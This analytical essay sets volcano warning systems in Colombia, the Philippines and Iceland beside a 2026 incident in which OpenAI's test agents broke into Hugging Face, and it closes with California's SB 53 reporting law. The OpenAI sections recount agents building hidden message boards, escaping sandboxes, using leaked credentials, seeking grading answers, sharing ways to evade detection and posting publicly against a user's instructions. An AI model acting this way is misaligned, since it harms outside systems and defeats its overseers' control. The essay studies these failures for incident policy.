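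Colombia's geological survey now runs three observatories, which watch 23 volcanoes around the clock. It opened the second, in Pasto, after the volcano Galeras reawakened in 1989. It founded the third, in Popayán, in 1993 with no crisis under way, so a government does not always need a disaster to act. As of 2021 the survey had not put its monitoring data online, so outside scientists were in much the same position as they were in Indonesia.

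A few scientists in the United States had wanted a travelling response team before 1985 but had found nobody to fund it. "Ruiz made it easier," Jeffrey Marso, a USGS geologist who reached the volcano days after the eruption, told Augliere. In 1986 USGS and the foreign disaster aid office set up the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, which keeps a team and a stock of portable instruments ready to go abroad. USGS's *Mobile Response Team Saves Lives in Volcano Crises* (1997) calls it the only team of its kind in the world. The program had helped in more than 30 crises by 2016.

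### Pinatubo

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions broke out on its north side on April 2, 1991. It had no monitoring instruments, although the Philippines already had a public body to monitor volcanoes, the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS). The first signals came from people nearby. Earth magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that nuns and members of the Aeta, the indigenous people of the mountain's slopes, travelled to alert the institute's director, Raymundo Punongbayan. PHIVOLCS brought in seismometers, which immediately picked up many small earthquakes, and soon declared a 10-kilometre-radius danger zone.

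Three members of the new US programme joined them in the third week of April with portable equipment. The two teams worked as one, so the records did not end up in separate offices as they had at Ruiz. No hazard map existed, so the scientists quickly made one by plotting the furthest that ash and mud had reached in past eruptions. The map closely matched the areas the volcano devastated on June 15, according to USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago*.

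In mid-May the scientists introduced a scale of five alert levels. Because the levels were defined partly by how soon an eruption might come, officials with no training in geology could act on them. The scientists began at level 2 and raised the alert to level 3 on June 5, which meant an eruption was possible within two weeks. On June 7 they raised it to level 4, which meant an eruption was possible within 24 hours, and on June 9 they declared level 5, an eruption in progress. The next morning the US Air Force began evacuating Clark Air Base, near the foot of the volcano.

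The climactic eruption on June 15 lasted more than ten hours. More than 15,000 American service members and relatives had already left Clark. Of the 20,000 Aeta on the slopes, all but about 20 got out before the eruption destroyed their villages. About 250 people died in the lowlands, where rain-soaked ash brought down thousands of roofs. Lahars in later rainy seasons raised the toll to more than 700, according to Live Science's *Pinatubo*.

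The Servicio Geológico Colombiano's *Hoja informativa volcan Nevado de Ruiz* rates Pinatubo at 6 on the standard index of explosivity and Ruiz at only 3 to 4. But comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of public monitoring, because they differed in other ways. Pinatubo built up steadily over ten weeks, and the USGS scientist Richard Hoblitt told Live Science that its pace was "just about right for people to react to it". Ruiz had its most alarming episode two months before it erupted, then gave little further warning. Pinatubo also stood beside a US air base that had helicopters to lend and commanders who could order their own people out. The scientists at Pinatubo also knew what had happened at Armero.

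### What it cost

By the reckoning of PHIVOLCS and USGS, between 5,000 and 20,000 people survived because of the forecasts. These are the agencies' own figures, and some of the Aeta might have fled without being told. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) sets out the money:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and forecasting in 1991 | Under $1.5 million |
| Earlier work that made the forecasts possible | About $15 million |
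| Evacuating, housing and feeding people | About $40 million |
| Property saved at the US bases | $200–275 million |
| Aircraft damage that airlines avoided | $50–100 million |

USGS concludes that the property saved was worth at least five times the total cost of about $56 million. Its minimum estimate of $250 million in savings is about four and a half times the cost, which is still an excellent return without counting lives saved. Most of that property was military equipment, however, so the same effort at a volcano surrounded only by farms would save much less in dollars.

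Most of the money went to evacuation, and very little to the 1991 monitoring. The $15 million is the least certain cost. It is roughly a tenth of what the two agencies spent on volcano hazards between 1980 and 1990, before anyone knew that Pinatubo would erupt.

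## Iceland: a private company's boreholes beside a public observatory

Government scientists ran the instruments at Pinatubo, but one of the most useful instruments at Svartsengi, in south-west Iceland, belongs to an energy company, HS Orka. The company runs a geothermal power plant there, near the town of Grindavík and beside the Blue Lagoon, a bathing resort. According to its *Consolidated Financial statements for the year 2025*, HS Orka is a private company that two investors own equally, and it supplies water to about 30,000 people, close to a tenth of Iceland's population.

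The Icelandic Meteorological Office (the Met Office) is a government agency that monitors volcanoes and the weather and issues warnings about both. The Met Office's *Þrjú ár frá upphafi eldsumbrota við Sundhnúksgígaröðina* (2026) describes how the crisis began. On November 10, 2023, magma forced its way into a 15-kilometre crack running under the town of Grindavík and out to sea, forming a sheet of magma that geologists call a dike. Instruments recorded more than 2,000 earthquakes in 24 hours, the ground sank by up to 1.3 metres, and the people of Grindavík had to leave. On December 18 an eruption began on the Sundhnúkur crater row, a line of craters north of the town. Eight more eruptions followed there by August 2025.

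### How a well can register moving magma

HS Orka's well SV-12 is almost 1.5 kilometres deep and about 1.5 kilometres from the crater row. The company once used it to produce steam, but has kept it only for measurements since 1999. In 2018 staff installed a pressure gauge 850 metres down to see how the underground reservoir responded as the plant drew fluid out and pumped some back. Before that, they measured the pressure about three times a year. The gauge failed in January 2023 and the company replaced it in June, four months before the unrest started.

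Thorvaldsson and Magnúsdóttir (2025), who both work for HS Orka, explain what the gauge picked up in *An Early Warning System for Volcanic Eruptions*. Hot water fills the pores and cracks in the rock around the well. When a dike opens nearby, it squeezes the rock, so the pores shrink and the water level rises. The gauge then measures a higher pressure because there is more water above it. This happens within minutes, whereas heat from magma would take months or years to change the pressure across a reservoir of that size. The rock at Svartsengi is porous and lets water move easily, which may be why the signal looks much the same each time.

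Icelandic scientists had seen the effect before. At Krafla, in northern Iceland, the water in one well stood 90 metres below the surface on the day before an eruption in April 1977. It rose to about 5 metres below the surface during the eruption, but nobody was monitoring the well minute by minute.

The dike of November 2023 raised the pressure at Svartsengi by more than 300 kilopascals, about three times atmospheric pressure. Gallagher, Þórvaldsson and colleagues report in *Onset of diking recorded by pressure spikes in geothermal groundwater monitoring wells* that later dikes were smaller and raised it by 20 to 150 kilopascals. Ordinary earthquakes can also change the pressure. A swarm in July 2022 raised it by about 29 kilopascals, but a third of that rise disappeared within half an hour.

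After the December eruption, HS Orka's staff found that the pressure had begun to climb steeply 35 minutes before lava appeared. They wrote software to check the gauge every minute and message the Met Office if the pressure rose faster than 0.2 kilopascals a minute, roughly the pressure added by two centimetres of water. The software went into use on January 11, 2024. Three days later it sent its first eruption warning, more than four hours ahead.

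### What the Met Office adds

A single well can show that something is squeezing the rock, but not where the magma is or how deep. The Met Office can work out much of that from its earthquake and ground-movement data. Between eruptions, the ground at Svartsengi swells as magma collects a few kilometres down, and the office uses the swelling to estimate how much has collected. But earthquakes alone often do not show whether an eruption is imminent, and Thorvaldsson and Magnúsdóttir write that the well data have become crucial to the office's assessments.

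The slow swelling is a poor guide to the date of an eruption. The Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Volcanic unrest Grindavik* reports that in early November 2024 the office calculated that the magma would not reach the volume needed for an eruption until the end of the month, and thought an eruption in November unlikely. One began on November 20. People near the crater row therefore depend on signs that appear in the last few hours or minutes. Strong wind can hide some of these signs by shaking seismometers and positioning receivers, but it does not affect a gauge 850 metres underground.

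### The night of July 16, 2025

The ninth eruption shows how the different kinds of data came together. Shortly after midnight the Civil Protection alarm went off, and HS Orka's staff on call left Svartsengi for the company's other geothermal plant, 15 kilometres away, from which they could run Svartsengi by remote control. The Icelandic Meteorological Office's *An eruption has started on Sundhnúksgígaröð crater row* (2025) is a running log of the hours that followed:

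- At 1:20 the office reported an intense swarm of earthquakes and signs that a dike was forming.
- At 1:55 it reported that the ground had moved only a little.
- At 2:11 it reported that the dike was growing southwards, the direction of Grindavík.
- At 2:25 it placed most of the earthquakes 4 to 6 kilometres down, which indicated that the magma was not yet heading for the surface.
- At 3:10 the strongest activity was further north, and the office updated its hazard assessment.
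- At 3:56 it announced an eruption.

A separate notice for pilots at 2:24 had set the aviation colour code at orange.

The log has no entry about the well. HS Orka wrote later that day that its system had issued a warning "around half past two", more than two hours before the eruption. If the eruption began just before four, that time and that interval cannot both be right. The Icelandic phrase for half past one is literally "half two", so a mistranslation may explain the difference. Either way, the warning came after the staff had left. The well data could have made the Met Office more confident that night, but the data did not start the evacuation.

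The boreholes mattered more on November 20, 2024. The pressure in them crossed the alarm threshold at 22:35, and the Met Office received the alarm at 22:37. Partly because of that alarm, Civil Protection warned of an imminent eruption, and employees left the Svartsengi power plant. Lava broke out at 23:14. It later disabled a power line and covered the Blue Lagoon's car park, according to HS Orka's *Embankments protect the Svartsengi Power Plant during seventh Eruption* (2024), but nobody was hurt.

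### Warning times, misses and false alarms

Thorvaldsson and Magnúsdóttir give times for the first seven eruptions:

| Eruption | Pressure crossed threshold | Message to Met Office | Eruption began | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 | 21:42 | None (no system yet) | 22:17 | None |
| January 14, 2024 | 3:24 | 3:37 | 7:57 | 4 h 20 min |
| February 8, 2024 | 5:29 | 5:37 | 6:02 | 25 min |
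| March 16, 2024 | 19:46 | None (server failure) | 20:23 | None |
| May 29, 2024 | 11:48 | 11:51 | 12:46 | 55 min |
| August 22, 2024 | 20:51 | 20:53 | 21:26 | 33 min |
| November 20, 2024 | 22:35 | 22:37 | 23:14 | 37 min |

In January the software took 13 minutes to send its message. The engineers later cut the delay to two or three minutes, which helps when the whole warning may last half an hour. January's warning time was the longest, probably because that eruption was the furthest south and the magma had further to travel. The eighth eruption, on April 1, 2025, also gave people more time than most. Earthquakes began at about 6:30, people left the Blue Lagoon and Grindavík, and lava appeared at about 9:45, according to the Icelandic Tourist Board's *Volcanic activity on Reykjanes Peninsula* (2025).

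In March 2024 the gauge registered the dike 37 minutes before the eruption, but a server was down at the outside consultancy that maintains it. HS Orka's engineers Thorvaldsson and Magnúsdóttir write in their paper that the authorities were therefore unable to warn the public. They may be giving their own system too much credit, since the Met Office had other instruments. The software now also sends an alert if no data arrive for 15 minutes. HS Orka was less candid than its engineers in a July 2025 news item, which said the system had given indications of every eruption since its creation.

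Several alarms were not followed by an eruption. On March 2, 2024, the software correctly detected a dike, but the magma stayed underground. The pressure signal cannot show whether a dike will reach the surface. Gallagher and colleagues count nine dikes after the first, seven of which led to eruptions.

Between May 21 and 25, 2024, the system sent several more warnings. Iceland Monitor's *Looking at the perimeter of the magma channel as well* (2024) reported at the time that the Met Office had found no increase in earthquakes or ground movement and had concluded that no magma was moving. Gas passing through the reservoir may have triggered the warnings. An eruption began four days after the last of these warnings. Two further false alarms, in June and July, probably came from faults in the gauge, which was working at the limit of its precision. The Met Office did not pass on the July alarm,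 because there were no earthquakes and the signal had the wrong shape.

HS Orka then changed the software's rule from averaging the rate of increase over five minutes to requiring three readings in a row above the threshold. On past data, the new rule would have picked out dikes and nothing else, but the engineers had chosen it by trying rules on those same data, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. By February 2025 the rule had caught two more eruptions without a false alarm, which is an encouraging but small sample.

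### Waiting for a tenth eruption

The ninth eruption ended on August 5, 2025, and magma began to collect again. In September the Met Office expected a period of high risk to begin on the 27th, when the volume would reach about 11 million cubic metres. It expected the volume to reach the upper threshold of 23 million around December 18, according to Iceland Monitor's *Increased likelihood of eruption starting tomorrow* (2025). Magma collected more slowly than forecast and passed the upper threshold in mid-February 2026, but no eruption followed. In March the office said the next eruption could be larger than the previous ones because more magma was available, according to Ísleifsson's *Mesta kvikusöfnun á milli eldgosa frá upphafi eldgosahrinu* (2026).

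By August 2026 the estimate had reached 29.1 million cubic metres. The Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Situation on the Reykjanes Peninsula* (2026), updated on October 27, still treats a new dike as the most likely outcome, but the office says the timing becomes less certain the longer the pause lasts. The office kept the volcano at alert level 2, "considerable increase in activity". By late November the tenth eruption had still not begun. The office expects little notice when it does, since past warnings have ranged from about 20 minutes to just over four hours.

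### Law, contract or goodwill

The gauge sends a reading every minute to a database run by COWI, a consultancy. HS Orka's software analyses the readings and automatically sends warnings to the Met Office. HS Orka says officials at the Met Office and Civil Protection use these warnings when deciding on evacuations. The Met Office seems to have access to more than the warnings. When a reporter asked about the company's boreholes in February 2025, Met Office specialist Elísabet Pálmadóttir replied, "we are monitoring them closely around the clock" (Iceland Monitor, *The warning will be very short*, 2025).

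HS Orka's engineers have published graphs of pressure before past eruptions, so outside scientists can check their claims afterwards. But their paper describes no live public feed like the earthquake catalogue at Mount Rainier. During a crisis, an outside volcanologist would have to rely on what the company and the Met Office chose to release.

Neither organization's published account of the system mentions a law or contract that obliges HS Orka to share the data, though a duty could still exist in an operating licence or in emergency law. The engineers present the system as the idea of the company's resource management department, and HS Orka calls its dealings with civil protection authorities "cooperation", so the sharing seems to have begun as goodwill. If it is still voluntary, the company could stop and leave the Met Office to rely on its own instruments, although the one recorded interruption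 was caused by a broken server.

### Why HS Orka shares

HS Orka has employees 1.6 kilometres from the nearest part of the dike, and they need to know when to leave. The company cannot judge this well from its own gauge. In May 2024 the pressure jumped repeatedly, and only the Met Office's earthquake data showed that an eruption was unlikely. HS Orka sends its readings to the Met Office and gets back a warning based on every available instrument. It also depends on the government for the embankments that have kept lava away from the plant.

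HS Orka has little to fear from what the gauge may show. An alarm reveals no failure by the company, which did not cause the magma to accumulate, whereas an AI developer that reports a dangerous model is reporting on its own product. An alarm also does little harm to HS Orka's business. Staff can run the plant remotely during an evacuation, and the company's accounts record only two eruptions that affected operations at Svartsengi, both to a limited extent.

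An automatic alarm lets HS Orka help protect people by reporting that the pressure is rising fast, without publishing its full pressure record. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the alarm. The full record is more sensitive because HS Orka installed the gauge to track how production affects the reservoir, and it tells investors in its accounts that the future output of its geothermal resource is uncertain and matters to its long-term performance.

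Sending the alarm to experts rather than straight to the public also helps. HS Orka could start with a crude rule and improve it over six months because the Met Office could catch a false alarm from a faulty gauge before the resort was evacuated. A company that had to warn the public itself would have reason to wait until it was sure. The owners of the seismographs at Ruiz in 1985 had no body like the Met Office to send their records to.

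All of these conditions hold at Svartsengi, so the case cannot show which matters most, or whether HS Orka would share its data as readily if one were missing. The company's willingness to share would face a harder test if the well data suggested that its own pumping was causing earthquakes.

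## What OpenAI saw before its models broke into Hugging Face

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI's alarms went only to its own staff, whereas HS Orka could send its alarms to a public observatory. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, but did not know who was behind it.

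OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, is the fullest account and includes a table of events timed to the minute. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check the main findings. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the models' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not examine the events of May or how OpenAI's staff responded, so information about who at the company knew what comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

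### Notes in the software store

OpenAI trains and tests a model by running many copies of it at once as "agents" that can use a computer to carry out a task. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, often with no internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a store inside its network. The store, which ran on a product called Artifactory, could reach the internet.

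On May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get online through the software store and failed, but it left a file there. OpenAI's table of events also lists an earlier file, from April 20, without explaining it. On May 12 another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

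By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. "Around the same time", according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The technical report does not identify the team or say whom it told. At least some people at OpenAI therefore held a warning signal more than six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

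Agents had already used Hugging Face's site without permission by then. On May 13 one of them searched it with a user's access token (a kind of password) that somebody had left exposed online. On May 26 others found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion, and it does not say when its staff found out about the activity. If they knew in May, they had a reason to call Hugging Face then.

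### The alerts of June 27 and July 5

A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents caused most of the later trouble. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI was testing both models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that test how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see the models' full ability.

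Some of the tasks may have no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the software store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network for ways in. Responders traced the scan to the test and worked out that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They do not seem to have found the previous day's takeover.

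The decision is understandable because ExploitGym asks models to attack software. Its users should expect occasional security alerts, and staff who stopped the test at every alert might never finish it. But the decision is harder to defend because the responders had investigated the alert and established that agents were communicating and moving around in ways that no task called for.

The test ran for another week. Late on July 4, a Saturday and a public holiday, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. Responders investigated an alert the next day and this time found a user account, repositories and plug-ins that no employee had made. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6 and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

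The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They fixed the flaw and restarted tests of the model that had helped exploit it. On July 6, the rebuilt store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are in Universal Time), another attempt succeeded.

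### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Agents set up a new message board later on July 8. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 10 an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

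OpenAI first said the agents broke in to get the test's answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how their work would be graded. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed a grader would check whether they had obtained them honestly. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own security system, which uses a language model to sort unusual events from routine noise. A combination of unusual events revealed the break-in. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,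 2026) quotes a reconstruction of the attack that covers about 17,600 actions, the last on the afternoon of July 13.

OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity. The attack may also have been winding down on its own, since METR found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12 and could not establish why.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, three days after the last recorded action. It told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and advised them to replace their access tokens. The company had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a freely available one without restrictions.

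### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. (Willison (2026) dates this contact to July 16 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI.) Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with the company's own tests.

By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the software store. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents took over one of the machines the store ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

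On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had used them. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation, so each company had been holding part of the evidence.

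OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, saying that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert on July 19 was unrelated to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done. The announcement also did not mention that staff had seen related behaviour in May, June and early July.

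### Where the signals stopped

| Date | Who saw what | What they did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said | August 26 |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a network scan to the agents | Let the test run | August 26 |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken over the software store | Shut it down, rebuilt it, and resumed tests two days later | August 5 |
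| By July 16 | Hugging Face found agents in its systems | Expelled them and told its users | July 16 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders found agents attacking its own network | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face | July 21 |

The August 5 entry is the talk OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison summarized the talk, and his timeline includes the outage in early July but not the team's observation in May or the alert on June 27.

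A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had identified it on June 27, but the leaders handling the takeover on July 5 did not know about it. Information was also divided at Ruiz in 1985, where two groups kept their seismograph records separate, but those groups belonged to different organizations. OpenAI held all of its own records and had the authority to combine them. The technical report acknowledges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, uses the stronger "should have" instead of "could have".

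The signals also stayed inside the company. OpenAI acted responsibly in telling JFrog on July 6 about a flaw in JFrog's product, but from a report of a software flaw, neither JFrog nor anyone it informed would have learned that a group of AI agents had found the flaw and used it for more than a week. That fact would have been more useful to Hugging Face, which hosts test materials that AI companies use and where agents had been looking for such materials since May. No one at OpenAI had a mandate like the one USGS has for volcanoes, which would have obliged them to pass on a warning before harm occurred. Whether the law required a report afterwards is a separate question.

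Hugging Face therefore had to find the intrusion itself. It did so within days, but it is a technology platform with its own security staff and computing power. Many organizations whose systems an agent might enter have neither. Even Hugging Face seems to have had trouble at the weekend, when most of the intrusion took place. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". On July 5, OpenAI could have warned hosting companies to watch for a certain kind of automated activity, even though nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was the target. Volcano observatories similarly warn of unrest without knowing which valley the mud will take.

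OpenAI also left another source of warning unused: the reasoning its models write out before they act. It has automatic monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and it already ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym tests. A person or program reading the text would have needed no special skill to see the problem. One agent that found the board in July, for example, declined to join in, reasoning that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

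### The GitHub posting and the German wiki

OpenAI had kept at least two other episodes private. The first involved the long-running model that it paused and later restored to a limited group of staff. During a test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. The user had told it to report results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the rules of the public contest behind the test asked for entries on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the contest rules. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted its method publicly.

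OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The contestants apparently took it for an ordinary submission, so in this case others could see the evidence, but only OpenAI could tell that it was a warning signal.

OpenAI described the episode on July 20, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the disclosure at least ten weeks after the event, which would date the posting to about May 11 or earlier. OpenAI publicly celebrated the same model's success in mathematics about two months before the disclosure, without mentioning any misbehaviour. It probably knew of the posting by then, having closed it quickly.

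Outsiders revealed the second episode. DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report from September 4, 2026, describes how agents turned it into another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. According to a timeline by Willison, they arrived on May 24. A moderator noticed the activity on June 2 and removed what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned briefly in July.

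Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a researcher, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI officials had known for weeks but said nothing while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to the break-in and would not have belonged in its report on it. A day after the story appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had misused wiki sites and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

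TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* may go too far in stating that no automated system detected the activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses connected with OpenAI, which the researchers took to mean that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they were right, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were running a message board on the open internet shortly before the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has not said when it found out.

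The wiki keeps a public history of edits, so two people with no access to OpenAI could reconstruct weeks of its agents' behaviour. Within days, volunteers had found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This public record is the closest AI has come to Mount Rainier's public earthquake catalogue, but it exists by accident and covers only agents that have already got out.

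### Anthropic and Meta look back

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. According to TNW, Anthropic found the cases it disclosed after OpenAI's first incident became public, when it audited 141,006 test runs.

So Anthropic already had records of a break-in, but it took news from a competitor to give somebody a reason to search them. This is an argument for disclosure that has little to do with blame. OpenAI's announcement was a warning signal for every company that ran similar tests, and it could have come earlier. The disclosures also make it harder to attribute the events at OpenAI to one company's carelessness, although three companies' statements are too few to show how common such break-ins are.

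### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI disclosed the connection between its tests and the intrusion one day after finding it, though it had no clear legal duty to do so. In a later 38-page report, it described a mistaken decision by its own on-call staff, which no outsider could have discovered, and admitted that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, though it set the terms of their inquiry. It also stopped all work on the research model and delayed its largest planned training run.

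Hugging Face told its users about the embarrassing breach within days and later published its own technical timeline, which ran to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

OpenAI disclosed some details after others had pressed for them. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking for "far more details" three days after the first announcement. On July 28 OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. The same day, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had broken into one of its customers' systems, according to *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the wiki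 episode only after Reuters had reported it. A company that publishes voluntarily can choose which incidents to describe and when, and of these incidents, only the Hugging Face intrusion had a victim that had already gone public.

### Were these signals like volcanic unrest?

Put in order, the events resemble the buildup to a volcanic eruption. Agents left a file, then left notes, reached the internet, took over a server, overloaded it and finally broke into another company. By the end of June, anyone who had watched the whole series would have been alarmed.

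Nobody watched these signals as a series at the time. OpenAI assembled them afterwards by searching the records of millions of training and test runs, and a search on that scale will turn up precursors to almost any incident. The technical report doesn't include a count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. The decision of June 27 would look like an ordinary misjudgement if on-call staff had looked into hundreds of network scans that summer and all the others were harmless, but much worse if there had been only five. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. For Mount Spurr, by contrast, they can read the notices from an episode of unrest that ended without an eruption, and HS Orka's engineers published their false alarms along with their successes.

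OpenAI did publish something like a background level for one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant during that run, but the rate of serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Seismologists at Mount Rainier likewise watched for changes in the character of the earthquakes as well as their number. OpenAI made its measurement only after the incident, so the result could not have served as a warning at the time.

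The comparison also fails because the early episodes at OpenAI helped to produce the later ones, so leaving the behaviour alone gave it time to develop. Agents passed on methods through the message board. Training rewarded some agents that got round their limits, and the research model learned during weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open. This makes OpenAI's position worse than that of scientists who ignore an earthquake swarm, since a swarm is mostly a symptom of moving magma and ignoring it does not make an eruption more likely.

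Acting on the signal also caused little disruption. OpenAI's staff had to consider stopping a test, while officials in Colombia had to consider moving thousands of people. When OpenAI did shut the software store down in July, it lost two days of cybersecurity testing. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one loses only two days of testing, so it should act on much weaker evidence than a governor would need to evacuate a town.

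OpenAI has since moved in this direction. For the most serious alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, responders would probably have paused the test of June 27 if OpenAI had rated the alert that serious. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the review it had tuned those monitors to recognize the behaviour in this incident, so this is weak evidence, like HS Orka's check of its new rule against old data. Staff would still have had to act on the page. On June 27 they investigated an alert and let the test run.

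## Incident reporting laws, tested on the OpenAI case

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had the only state law in force that required AI companies to report dangerous incidents to the government. On August 10, a state official told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, identifies the official as Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. OpenAI had already told the public about the break-in, but in the state's view, it did not have to tell the government.

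### What SB 53 requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must file a report when it discovers a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models, whether or not the public can use that model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

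- Stolen or altered weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control: a model escapes control and this causes death or injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

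A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

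The company has 15 days from discovery to report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal.

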